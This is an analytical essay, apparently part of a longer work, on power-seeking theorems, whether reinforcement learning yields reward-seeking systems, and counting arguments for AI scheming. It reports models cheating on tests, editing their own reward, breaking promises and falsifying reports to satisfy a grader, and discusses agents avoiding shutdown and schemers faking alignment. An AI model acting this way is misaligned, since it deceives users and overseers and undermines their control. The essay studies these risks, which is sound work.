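In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), a memo originally written for a retreat, Turner argued that much of the case for existential risk from AI rests on confused ideas. He said that one of them, the belief that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers, had led him to work on the theorems: "I personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems." In a footnote, he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and listed his two papers on power-seeking as examples.

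The footnote is a joke at his own expense and gives no separate reason for rejecting the second paper. The main text criticises a different counting argument, about AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims, and doesn't discuss retargetability. Grouping the two is understandable, since the second paper also counts parameter settings. But the memo doesn't explain why a paper he had recommended as more realistic in 2023 had become irrelevant by 2024.

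The memo's conclusion is also narrower than its title. Turner disputed the claim that scaling up language models, training them on text and then lightly adjusting them with human feedback will produce systems that scheme against their developers, even though nobody trained those systems to pursue goals. He explicitly excluded cases where developers train an AI to act autonomously.

A commenter asked about one such case, in which developers train a system with powerful internal reasoning for a very long time and reward it for outcomes in rich environments. The system eventually learns to pursue goals in many different circumstances. Turner agreed that this might be a serious mistake, because developers who deliberately train a system to be an agent may well succeed, and its goals might be broad in scope. But it wasn't obvious to him that such training would lead to disaster by default. The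 exception matters more now than in early 2024, because developers train their leading models to carry out long tasks as agents.

Turner also remained worried about power in AI systems, but because people might give the systems power or use them to get it. He listed people who turn models into agents and assign them large projects, competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, misuse by states, and the concentration of wealth and power in opaque decision-making systems and their owners. He still wanted developers to test models for scheming, and thought it reasonable for rules to require specific countermeasures if anyone observed a system seeking power on its own. In September 2024 he added a note to his announcement of the second paper, saying that he was no longer as pessimistic about the technical problem of alignment and that most of the risk he still saw came from misuse.

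### What Turner withdrew and what he kept

Turner first stopped using optimal policies as a model of trained agents, and later stopped treating a reward function as a description of what an agent wants, but he has never withdrawn a proof. In the memo's footnote he goes further and rejects the relevance of the counts themselves, though he has argued for this less fully than for the point about reward.

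He still thought the theorems could apply to agents with goals of their own. In his note to Ngo, he wrote that they are still interesting when applied to an agent's internal utility function, defined over the possibilities that the agent itself represents when it plans. The announcement of the second paper similarly describes its results as informative about decision-makers that "care about things", meaning that they choose based on how many diamonds or paperclips a decision leads to. On this reading, the theorems reshuffle the values that the agent assigns to outcomes when it plans, and the reward signal matters only because it helped to shape those values.

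In the AXRP interview, Turner had already said that the argument covers a learned optimiser, a trained network that compares plans and carries out one that does well by its own learned objective. He said such a network would seek power under most of the objectives it might have. In 2021 he held this view alongside the one about specified rewards, but only the view about specified rewards depended on the assumption he later rejected. His view about learned optimisers still depends on a large assumption, that training produces networks that plan in this way. The theorems take such a planner as given, so this has to be shown separately.

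## Whether training on reward produces a system that aims at reward

In the theorems, each reshuffled reward function stands for a different goal. Turner's 2022 essay on reward explains why he stopped treating reward functions as goals for trained networks. The essay concerns policy gradient methods, which developers also use on today's language models. Lambert (2026) estimates in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that reinforcement learning now takes more computing power than the initial training on text.

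### What one update does

The training program lets the network choose an action a, records the reward r, and changes the network's weights θ by

change in θ = η × r × ∇ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the network gave the action, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The last factor, ∇ log π(a), is the direction in which the weights must move to make that action more probable, and the reward only multiplies this direction.

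Suppose that a cleaning robot has two actions. It can put rubbish in a bin, for a reward of 1, or press a button that triggers a reward of 5. Its network has a single weight w, and it uses the bin with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Using the bin then raises w by η × r × the probability of pressing the button, and pressing the button lowers w by η × r × the probability of using the bin. If w starts at 0, the two actions are equally likely. With η = 1, a single update has these effects (the rows with rewards of 0 and 2 show what other rewards for using the bin would do):

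| Action taken | Reward | New w | New chance of using the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Bin | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Bin | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Button | 5 | −2.5 | 8% |

Doubling the reward doubles the change in w. A robot that starts at even odds will soon try the button and then choose it more often.

Now suppose that w starts at 9.2, so that the robot presses the button about once in 10,000 tries. If training lasts 1,000 tries, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the robot never presses it. In that case, the size of the button's reward has no effect on training. The optimal policy for this reward function presses the button every time, while the trained policy almost always uses the bin. But one accidental press during training would lower w by about 5 and raise the chance of another press from 0.01 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

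In practice, most training methods compare each reward with an average, so only better-than-usual actions become more probable. A large network also uses the same weights for many actions, so an update on one action affects others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for this effect in language models, in which the change in an answer's probability is proportional to its current probability times a sum that measures how far updates on other answers carry over to it. An action the network never tries can therefore become more likely because training reinforced a similar one, but its own reward still has no effect.

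The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar equation to forecast the results of training. It predicts how a language model's behaviours will change, using how common each one was before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favoured it. With one constant fitted on a single run, the predicted gains in reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. Starting frequencies were informative, but some behaviours became far more or far less common during training. So the network's starting point matters, as Turner's argument requires, but a behaviour that is rare at the start need not stay rare.

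### Turner's argument

Turner calls an agent a **reward optimizer** if it gets a lot of reward and, when it can have only one, reliably chooses reward over completing the task. If the task were eating pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward over the pizza. The definition is about choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward anywhere in its network. Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not, in general, produce such agents.

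His argument begins with the update rule. Reward changes the weights so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. The rule does not require the network to represent reward, let alone aim at it. The algorithm uses the reward function to determine how to change the weights, although engineers often read the function as a statement of how good each outcome is. This premise about the update rule is correct for policy gradient methods.

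The next premise is about which changes are easiest to make. Turner held that updates mostly build on what the network already computes. When a robot puts rubbish in a bin, its network is probably processing the rubbish, the bin and the movement of its arm, so those are the computations that the update strengthens. After many updates the robot has a strong tendency to notice rubbish and put it away. (Turner first wrote that reward reinforces existing computations, then softened this in November 2022, because updates can also create new ones.)

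Turner then argued that early in training, a successful action is unlikely to come from the thought "this will bring reward". If the robot works in a blue room, it could equally well think that putting rubbish away will make the wall blue, and training would reinforce that thought just as much. He saw no better reason to expect a robot obsessed with reward than one obsessed with blue walls.

In the last step, the robot has become clever enough to understand the button and, on Turner's account, already cares about rubbish. It leaves the button alone because it can foresee that pressing it would train it to press again and then put less rubbish away. Turner conceded that a robot that pressed the button by accident early on would learn to press it, as in the numerical example, and advised keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effect.

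The last step itself relies on instrumental convergence, since the robot protects its present goal just as Omohundro's chess robot would. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope concluded that such an AI would probably want to control the button, to stop anyone from using it to change its values. So an agent may seek power over the people who reward it even if it doesn't care about reward.

Turner had once cited to Ngo the proofs that certain algorithms converge to the optimal policy. He later argued that these proofs do not show that real agents will aim at reward, using cocaine as an example. Value iteration, one such algorithm, passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. If taking cocaine on the other side of the world carries an enormous reward, that value eventually reaches wherever you are now, and the algorithm sends you there to take it. People are not compelled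 in this way by rewards they have never experienced. The proofs for agents that learn by trial require them to keep trying every action, and a real agent that did that would soon destroy itself.

Turner also cited people as evidence, since they mostly come to care about friends or dogs instead of the brain's reward signal. This evidence is less clear than the rest. In a footnote, he guessed that most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure. He doubted that pleasure and the brain's reward signal are the same thing. If they are different, the pizza example does less to weaken his argument, but people are also a less useful comparison.

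### Reshuffled rewards and reshuffled goals

The example of the robot with the button shows how this argument affects the theorems. The robot gets a reward of 1 for the bin and 5 for the button, and swapping these rewards gives the other member of the orbit. An optimal robot chooses whichever option has the reward of 5, so it presses the button in one case and uses the bin in the other. The trained robot that never tries the button uses the bin in both. Because swapping the rewards doesn't change what the trained robot does, the training process fails Turner and Tadepalli's test of retargetability from the bin to the button.

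The rewards for states that the agent never visits in training have no effect either. If two reward functions differ only in the reward for disabling the off switch, and the agent never disabled it in training, then training on either function produces exactly the same network, given the same starting weights and random choices. In the theorems, however, the two functions count as different goals, which may have opposite optimal policies.

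Even where a swap does change the trained behaviour, the new goal need not match the new reward, as the CoinRun example showed. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this kind of side effect inside a language model. In one experiment, the researchers tracked internal features of the model through 20 updates on school mathematics problems. They predicted how the features would change using the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology in which a trait spreads according to how closely it correlates with reproductive success. With reward in place of reproductive success, the predictions were accurate, and the researchers didn't need to know what any of the features meant to make them.

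A count of reward functions can't be used as a count of learned goals, but that doesn't show that the goals training produces are safer than the rewards.

### The objection from selection

Selecting for a quantity, such as reward, doesn't by itself produce minds that pursue it. Developers use reinforcement learning because it produces systems that get high reward, and they discard methods and models that don't. Turner argued that if this showed that the remaining systems aim at reward, the same reasoning would show that evolution produced animals that aim at passing on as many genes as possible. But people mostly pursue food, sex, status and their children's welfare, and many use contraception.

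He added that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies it. If agents get reward exactly when they put rubbish away, one that wants clean floors scores as well as one that wants reward.

That reply is strongest when reward always matches success at the task during training, but often it doesn't. A coding model may get full marks for a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. In such cases, a model that aims to pass the tests scores better than one that aims to solve the problem. Turner is right that selection doesn't settle whether a trained system will aim at reward, but when scoring is faulty, selection tends to favor systems that do.

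### Gwern's objection

In 2023 Turner added a note to the essay restricting its claim to model-free policy gradient methods. A model-based method predicts what its actions will lead to and plans with those predictions, while a model-free method adjusts the policy directly from experience. The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that the claim fails even with this restriction, because a model-free method can train a network that itself learns to plan for reward.

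Gwern's example is a choice between two levers, of which only the left gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull left. If the experimenters stop training and move the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left, as Turner would predict. Suppose the same method is instead used to train a network that has a memory and receives the history of its own rewards, and the experimenters repeatedly switch the rewarded lever during training. When the reward moves after this network's weights are frozen, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times, gets nothing, and then changes sides. It treats the missing rewards as evidence that the levers have changed and acts to get the reward back.

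This is a standard result in research on systems that learn how to learn, and it refutes any claim that model-free training can't produce a network that pursues reward. However, the result depends on the network being able to see its rewards, and on there being no strategy except following them that keeps working when the levers change. The levers also involve no task apart from getting reward, so the example can't show whether the network would choose reward over a task if the two conflicted, and Turner's definition depends on that choice.

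*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) provides some evidence for the part of Gwern's point about planning. The researchers used model-free methods to train networks with memory in a simulated world where agents must find food and survive. The agents remembered several facts about each patch of food and developed what the researchers call implicit future planning. The study does not show whether this planning aims at reward or at food, because the two coincide in that world.

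Turner had already written that AIXI, one of the idealisations Ngo had criticised, would maximise reward, and that some training algorithm might also produce reward optimizers. He suspected that the key factor is how much of a system's computation goes into searching for good actions while it runs. Another participant gave the example of a program that generates several answers with a language model and returns the one that a scoring model rates highest. That program optimises a reward because its designers wrote the search into it. Gwern and Turner agree about such cases and disagree mainly about how often ordinary training will produce something similar inside a network. Gwern answered that this depends on the data, the computing power and the length of training, so it is a question for experiments.

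### Reward hacking and aiming at reward

By 2025 language models were often caught cheating on their tasks, and people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. He replied in a later essay that "reward hacking" had come to mean two things. One is finding an unintended way to score well, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of computing them. The other is trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the code that calculates it. Turner's thesis was about the second kind, and he maintained that nearly everything researchers had observed was the first.

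As evidence, Turner cited an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to edit its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner acknowledged that this tests only for tampering. A model could also leave the scoring code alone but choose answers because they bring reward, and he knew of no reliable test for that. It is also inconclusive when a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" in its reasoning. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AI systems talk in its training text, wanting reward as a means to something else, or wanting it for itself.

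Turner did withdraw the blue-room argument's premise that a system early in training doesn't yet think about reward. A language model has read about reinforcement learning, reward and misbehaving AI before its reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can occur from the start and training can strengthen them. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason and partly because models may imitate the familiar portrayal of clever AIs as always wanting reward.

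He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously. To prove him wrong, a published result must show a system that chooses reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time in varied situations, without anyone deliberately training it to. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it. That last condition makes the test stricter than the 2022 definition, which a system could meet by only preferring reward to the task. A system that always did whatever the scoring program rated highest, against the user's wishes, could therefore meet the old definition without disproving the new prediction.

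### Evidence from OpenAI's o3

In July 2026, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI attempted something close to the test that Turner said was missing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, with a shorter account in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the automated process that scores its work) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that aims to help its users and one that aims to satisfy its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers changed what the models believed.

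Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then had both copies write code and measured how closely each one's style matched the grader's preference. The documents needed to include conflicting preferences so that the researchers could tell whose preference the models were following. In earlier trials that gave only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

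The researchers used three style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, and set four parties against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They started from four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. The balance between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, which counts against the explanation that later versions simply absorb documents better.

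A further experiment set honesty against finishing the job. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't complete the task without it. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Told the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
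| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A similar pattern appeared in a task that the model could finish only by falsifying reports.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one of the style choices, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may cheat without seeking reward, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit, and that a model that constantly reasons about its grader may still behave well. But in these two models, training that rewarded cheating increased both cheating and reward-seeking.

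These results weaken Turner's position as a forecast about language models. He had expected reward to be at most a secondary concern of trained systems, but a model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward, and this dependence grew with further training. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that unspoken reasoning about graders grew during the training of Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model earned less reward, though its behaviour changed mostly in style and presentation.

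The experiments don't quite offer the choice in Turner's definition. Code works equally well with single or double quotation marks, so a model can side with the grader and still complete the task. In the promise experiment, the model that pleases the grader also completes the task, but does so dishonestly. One transcript does fit the definition. A user asks for a random odd number, stray text indicates that the grader rewards even numbers, and a late version of o3 answers 4. The researchers say that they picked their transcripts for effect. Across their tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 acted to satisfy the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of runs, which is frequent but well short of "reliably". The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval as an end from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

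All the evidence about change over time comes from one training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports a first attempt to repeat the procedure on another model, Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs in a way that affected its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had to refine their documents and training extensively before the method worked.

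### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a reason to expect models to differ. The paper, published the day before the Olmo result, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

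Training in more varied environments can favor reward-seeking over tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose that training consists of 10,000 updates, spread evenly over the environments. A trick that works in only one environment has up to 1,000 chances of reinforcement if there are 10 environments, but only up to 10 if there are 1,000. The habit of working out what the grader wants can be reinforced in all 10,000 updates in both cases. *Physics of RL*, an analysis of a simplified model, reaches a similar conclusion and also finds that the rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more variety it takes for it to win. The boundary between where reward-seeking wins and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when its initial rarity and the variety of environments are plotted on logarithmic scales.

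Turner raised this possibility in 2022. He wrote that if a system were trained on many kinds of tasks, such as mazes and sonnets, every task might strengthen its thoughts about reward, while only one would strengthen each specialized skill. He treated this as a complication, but it may now be the normal case, since Lambert estimates that current training uses about a million environments.

However, a variety of environments also favours careful reading, arithmetic and working out what the user meant, because these too are useful almost everywhere. Training favours reward-seeking over the wish to do what the user meant only where the two lead to different scores, so the accuracy of the graders matters as much as the number of environments. Van der Weij and colleagues offer a way to measure these pressures. Their prediction is a reason to doubt that Turner's thesis will hold for broadly trained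 models, but it isn't an observation of a reward optimizer.

### What a reward optimizer would restore

If training did produce a system that aimed at reward, its reward function would describe its goal, as the early papers assumed. That would satisfy one premise of the theorems, but someone would still have to show that the environment has the required symmetries, that the system is good enough at finding the best outcomes or can be redirected to them, and that its actual reward function is typical of its orbit.

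The meaning of "aiming at reward" also matters. In a Markov decision process, each state has a fixed reward that the agent can't change. A system that wanted a high number in the computer that records its score would have a different kind of goal, and that goal would be the same whether its designers rewarded tidy rooms or chess victories. Since there would be no variety of goals to count, an argument that such a system would seek power would have to ask directly whether controlling that computer, and the people who could switch it off, would help keep the number high.

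Whether a system that aimed at reward would seek power would depend on how far ahead it planned. The strongest theorems concern agents that give the distant future almost full weight. A model that aims only at a good score on its present task may cheat, flatter or break a promise to get one, but have little use for power that would help only after the task is over.

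## Whether counting goals predicts what training produces

The theorems give the share of an orbit's members that favour an action. Forecasting what one system will do also requires knowing how probable each member is.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that equal weights may be unrealistic. They wrote in 2021 that, without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power wherever their conditions hold. But designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which is relevant information, and Thorstad later built an objection on this. Turner and colleagues doubted that trying would be enough, since the members of an orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify.

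How unequal the probabilities must be to reverse the conclusion depends on the number of partners. Suppose that each member of an orbit that favours shutdown has n separate partners that favour staying on, as in the stronger versions of the theorems. If all members are equally likely, the probability of drawing one that favours shutdown is at most 1/(n+1). If each member that favours shutdown is w times as likely as each of the others, the limit rises to w/(w+n). With 99 partners, the limit is 1 per cent when w is 1, 50 per cent when w is 99, and 99 per cent when w is about 10,000.

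When n is large, the conclusion therefore holds despite modest differences in probability. But in neural networks, the differences can be far larger than 10,000 to one.

### The parallel with memorisation

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, applied the same kind of reasoning to a question that experiments have already answered. They were criticizing an argument, set out in a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, that training will probably produce a schemer, which is an AI system that pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. According to the argument, a system with almost any long-term goal might scheme, whereas a system that behaves well for the right reasons needs a fairly specific goal, so there are more possible schemers.

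Suppose a network takes ten yes-or-no inputs, which have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and gives a yes-or-no answer. The correct rule is to copy the first input, and training teaches the network the right answers for 900 of the combinations. The other 124 answers can be anything, so 2¹²⁴ functions (about 2 × 10³⁷) fit the training data perfectly. Only one of them is right everywhere. A function drawn at random from this set would get about half of the 124 unseen answers right, and only about one in a billion trillion would get at least 90 per cent of them right.

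Belrose and Pope describe a case in which researchers trained networks on 992 of the 100 million possible problems in adding four-digit numbers, and the networks generalised to problems they had not seen. Counting the functions that fit the training data wrongly predicts that the networks would only memorise their examples. About 10 to the power of 430,096,561 functions fit those 992 answers, and the share that gets even half of the other problems right was too small for standard mathematical software to compute.

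The count also implies that larger networks should do worse on new examples, because they can represent more functions. In practice, wider networks usually do better.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on new data, though ordinary training doesn't find them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data and close to chance on new data. Many had weights close to those of a normally trained network, which got 98.5 per cent of new examples right.

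Turner drew the same parallel in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. Both arguments infer that training will find a function with some property because most functions have it, but this inference fails for memorisation. He concluded that the count of possible schemers provides almost no evidence that training will produce one.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that, without a reason to favour any outcome, one should treat all outcomes as equally likely. It works for dice because people make dice to land on each side equally often. Elsewhere the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Anything has a 50 per cent chance if the only two outcomes are that it happens and that it doesn't. (The uniform distribution used to calculate POWER has the same weakness, as splitting *hug* into two states showed.)

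Some philosophers would keep the principle but apply it only to whatever most fundamentally explains the outcome. Counting goals might then be legitimate if a network had a separate "goal slot", whose contents someone could change while the rest of the network pursued the new goal equally well. The theorems on optimal policies have this structure, because reshuffling the rewards changes what the agent pursues but not how well it pursues it. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such networks, because a system ready to pursue any goal would have to learn much that is useless for its present task, and specialising is usually more efficient.

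Carlsmith preferred a looser version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope reply that the same could once have been said of memorisation. That is fair, but it also shows what the looser version gets right, since it was reasonable to take memorisation seriously before anyone had tested large networks.

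The parallel shows that a count of goals alone doesn't predict what training produces, but it doesn't show that networks learn the goals their developers want. In the ten-input example, the unseen inputs are of the same kind as the training inputs. An opportunity to disable an off switch may be unlike anything in training, and networks often behave in unintended ways in unfamiliar situations. Belrose and Pope still put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Rejecting an argument for scheming can't justify a figure that low. They briefly give other reasons, such as that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle cue.

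### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training selects settings for a network's weights rather than selecting a function directly, and many different settings can produce the same function. Counting settings, or programs, instead of functions reverses the prediction about memorisation.

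A simple rule gets more weight because it leaves more bits free. Suppose a file of 2,000 bits describes what the network does. Copying the first input might take 100 of those bits, and the other 1,900 can hold anything without affecting the answers, so 2¹⁹⁰⁰ files follow the correct rule. A file that memorises the 900 training answers needs at least 900 bits for them, so there are at most 2¹¹⁰⁰ such files, whatever they answer on the other inputs. Files that follow the simple rule therefore outnumber those that memorise by at least 2⁸⁰⁰ to one.

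Hubinger agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but said his own arguments about deceptive systems had always been about counting parameter settings or programs. He also accepted that nobody understands the space of network parameters well enough to count parameter settings properly.

Turner used this admission in his answer, which he added to the memo a few days after the essay appeared. If nobody can count parameter settings, he wrote, Hubinger's arguments can't have been based on such a count. If they were based on the Solomonoff prior, an idealised rule that gives shorter computer programs more weight, Turner considered them even weaker than a count of functions, which at least has something to do with neural networks. A sound argument would need an estimate of what share of the possible weight settings leads to scheming. Turner noted that researchers in a subfield of machine learning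 study which functions networks tend to learn, and still find it hard to predict how an unfamiliar network will generalise.

Turner is right that the idealised count can't give a probability for a real network. But Hubinger's reply explains why the failure of one count doesn't discredit every argument based on weighing possibilities against one another. A correct weighting would have to predict both that networks generalise and something about their goals.

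In a later exchange under the essay, one commenter said that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing. A program that specifies a particular goal, such as helpfulness, is longer than one that leaves the goal blank and uses whatever random bits are there. The shorter program therefore corresponds to a vast number of different goals, nearly all of them unwanted. Another commenter asked what the counting still added to the argument. Because every lottery ticket has the same chance, you can infer from the fact that most tickets lose that yours probably will too. But if some goals are much more probable than others, you can infer very little from how many there are.

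Weighting goals by simplicity drastically changes how probability is spread over an orbit. A reward function that gives 1 to half of 1,024 states and 0 to the other half has an orbit of about 2¹⁰¹⁹ members, nearly all of which look like random noise. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 100 bits, so fewer than one member in 2⁹¹⁸ has such a description. If training strongly favours goals that are simple to describe, almost all the probability falls on this tiny fraction of the orbit.

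The theorems guarantee nothing about the simple goals in an orbit. Every simple goal could favour shutdown while most goals in the whole orbit still favoured power. The simple goals could also favour power more strongly than the others. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is short and gives an agent good reason to stay on, but "switch yourself off" is even shorter. Only examining the simple goals themselves can show whether they tend to favour power.

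### A proof about trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar accounted for training before counting goals, by reshuffling only those that fit the agent's behaviour in training. Their **training-compatible goal set** contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action in each visited state is the best available. They model the learned goal as a uniform random draw from this set.

Their proof that most of these goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown works by swapping two rewards. Let T be the reward of the shutdown state, which the agent receives only once, and let x be the reward of a state that it can keep revisiting. Let V be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to that state. If it reaches the state on the first step and returns every second step, then

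V = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …

which is about 5.3 when γ is 0.9.

The proof requires V to be greater than 1. If shutdown is optimal, T is at least xV, so T is greater than x unless both are zero. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down brings x, while going to the other state and revisiting it brings TV. Since TV is greater than x, shutdown is no longer optimal.

With n revisitable states, there are n such swaps, and each produces a different goal because it puts the large reward T in a different place. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem then gives a majority of at least n to one for avoiding shutdown.

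The discount rate γ determines which states count towards n. Suppose the agent can settle in a distant room and collect a reward there at every step. At γ = 0.9, V is greater than 1 only if the agent can reach the room within 22 steps. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 459 steps. A swap can therefore redirect a more far-sighted agent to more places, so the guaranteed majority grows.

One step of the proof needs a stronger assumption than the paper states. Krakovna and Kramar say that reshuffling the rewards of unvisited states always leaves a goal compatible with training, because the agent never received those rewards. But a goal is compatible only if the agent's actions in training were optimal for it, which also depends on the rewards of states the agent could have reached but didn't. Suppose a robot could have left its building for a garden during training but never did. If a swap gives the garden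 an enormous reward, staying indoors is no longer optimal, so the new goal doesn't fit the robot's behaviour. The paper assumes that the agent can't return from the new situation to its training states, but the proof also requires that the agent couldn't have reached the new states during training. This condition holds when designers move an agent to a new level of a game, but it may not hold for an off switch that was within reach during training.

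The larger problem is the assumption that training picks a goal at random. Krakovna and Kramar remove the goals that conflict with training, but they still treat the remaining ones as equally likely. A compatible goal must fit the visited states, just as a function in the ten-input example must fit the 900 training answers. This requirement leaves the rewards of unvisited states open, like the other 124 answers. A similar assumption about functions, that training has no preference among those that fit, would lead us to expect networks that only memorise.

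Nobody can draw uniformly from an unbounded set of reward functions, but the proof assumes only that goals in the same orbit are equally likely. The w/(w+n) formula shows that the conclusion still holds if their probabilities differ somewhat. If 1,000 revisitable states are available, goals that favour shutdown could each be ten times as likely as the others, and the agent would still avoid shutdown with a probability of about 99 per cent. However, a developer who trains a system to accept shutdown is trying to make those goals far more likely, and could do so by much more than a factor of ten.

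The paper's own example, CoinRun, suggests that the draw is far from uniform. In new levels, the trained agents ran to the end and ignored a coin placed elsewhere. An agent whose goal gave arbitrary rewards to unvisited states might have headed for any corner. Running to the end was the wrong goal, but it was a simple continuation of what the agents had learned. A commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem. The agents then learned to go for the coin, even though astronomically many strange goals would still have fitted those episodes.

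*The Veto Variable* says that Krakovna and Kramar's result still relies on an idealisation, but one about compatibility with training instead of optimality. Tarsney argues more generally that a power-seeking theorem gives the instrumental convergence thesis only limited support if it requires substantial assumptions about goals or situations, because the thesis is supposed to hold for a wide range of both.

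### Estimating which goals training favours

A better forecast would weight each goal by two things:

probability of a goal after training ∝ its prior weight × how strongly training favours the behaviour it produces

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior weight covers everything that makes a goal easier or harder for a network to acquire, apart from the rewards its behaviour earns. Krakovna and Kramar's model is a special case in which all goals have the same prior weight, and the other factor is 1 for compatible goals and 0 for the rest.

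*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts that, in systems trained by reinforcement learning, a motivation will become influential to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Three kinds of system could do equally well by this standard: one that seeks reward or something closely tied to it, one that behaves well in order to be deployed and pursue a long-term goal later, and one with a collection of narrower motivations that together earn a high reward.

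Since training could favour all three equally, which one results depends on the prior. The essay still treats the large number of possible long-term goals as a reason to expect scheming, but it also considers other factors, such as what the model learned from text before reinforcement learning, how simple a motivation is to represent, and how much extra reasoning it requires. A schemer has to work out why good behaviour serves its hidden goal, while a system that aims only for reward can skip that step. The essay gives no numbers for these influences, so it is more a list of things to estimate than a forecast.

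*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) does report measurements, though for much simpler agents. Brown and Young trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents again with a different object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

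Training didn't determine which of two unfamiliar objects an agent should choose, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some of an agent's choices predicted which object it would favour in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Agents tended to choose by shape more than by colour. They also kept valuing features from the first round of training after a second round that didn't reward those features, and already valuing one feature made it harder for them to learn to value a new one.

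Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which each feature has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training raises the value of the goal object, and the features that the network learns most readily get most of the increase. A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose that each round of training continues until the goal is worth 5, and that shape gets four-fifths of any increase and colour one-fifth. The feature values are then:

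| Feature | After red cross | After red cross, then red ring | After red ring only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Red | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |

After the first round, a red ring is already worth 1 because it is red, so the second round adds only 4, of which 3.2 goes to the ring shape. An agent trained on both objects would still choose a blue cross over a blue ring about 69 per cent of the times it reached either, even though its most recent goal was a ring.

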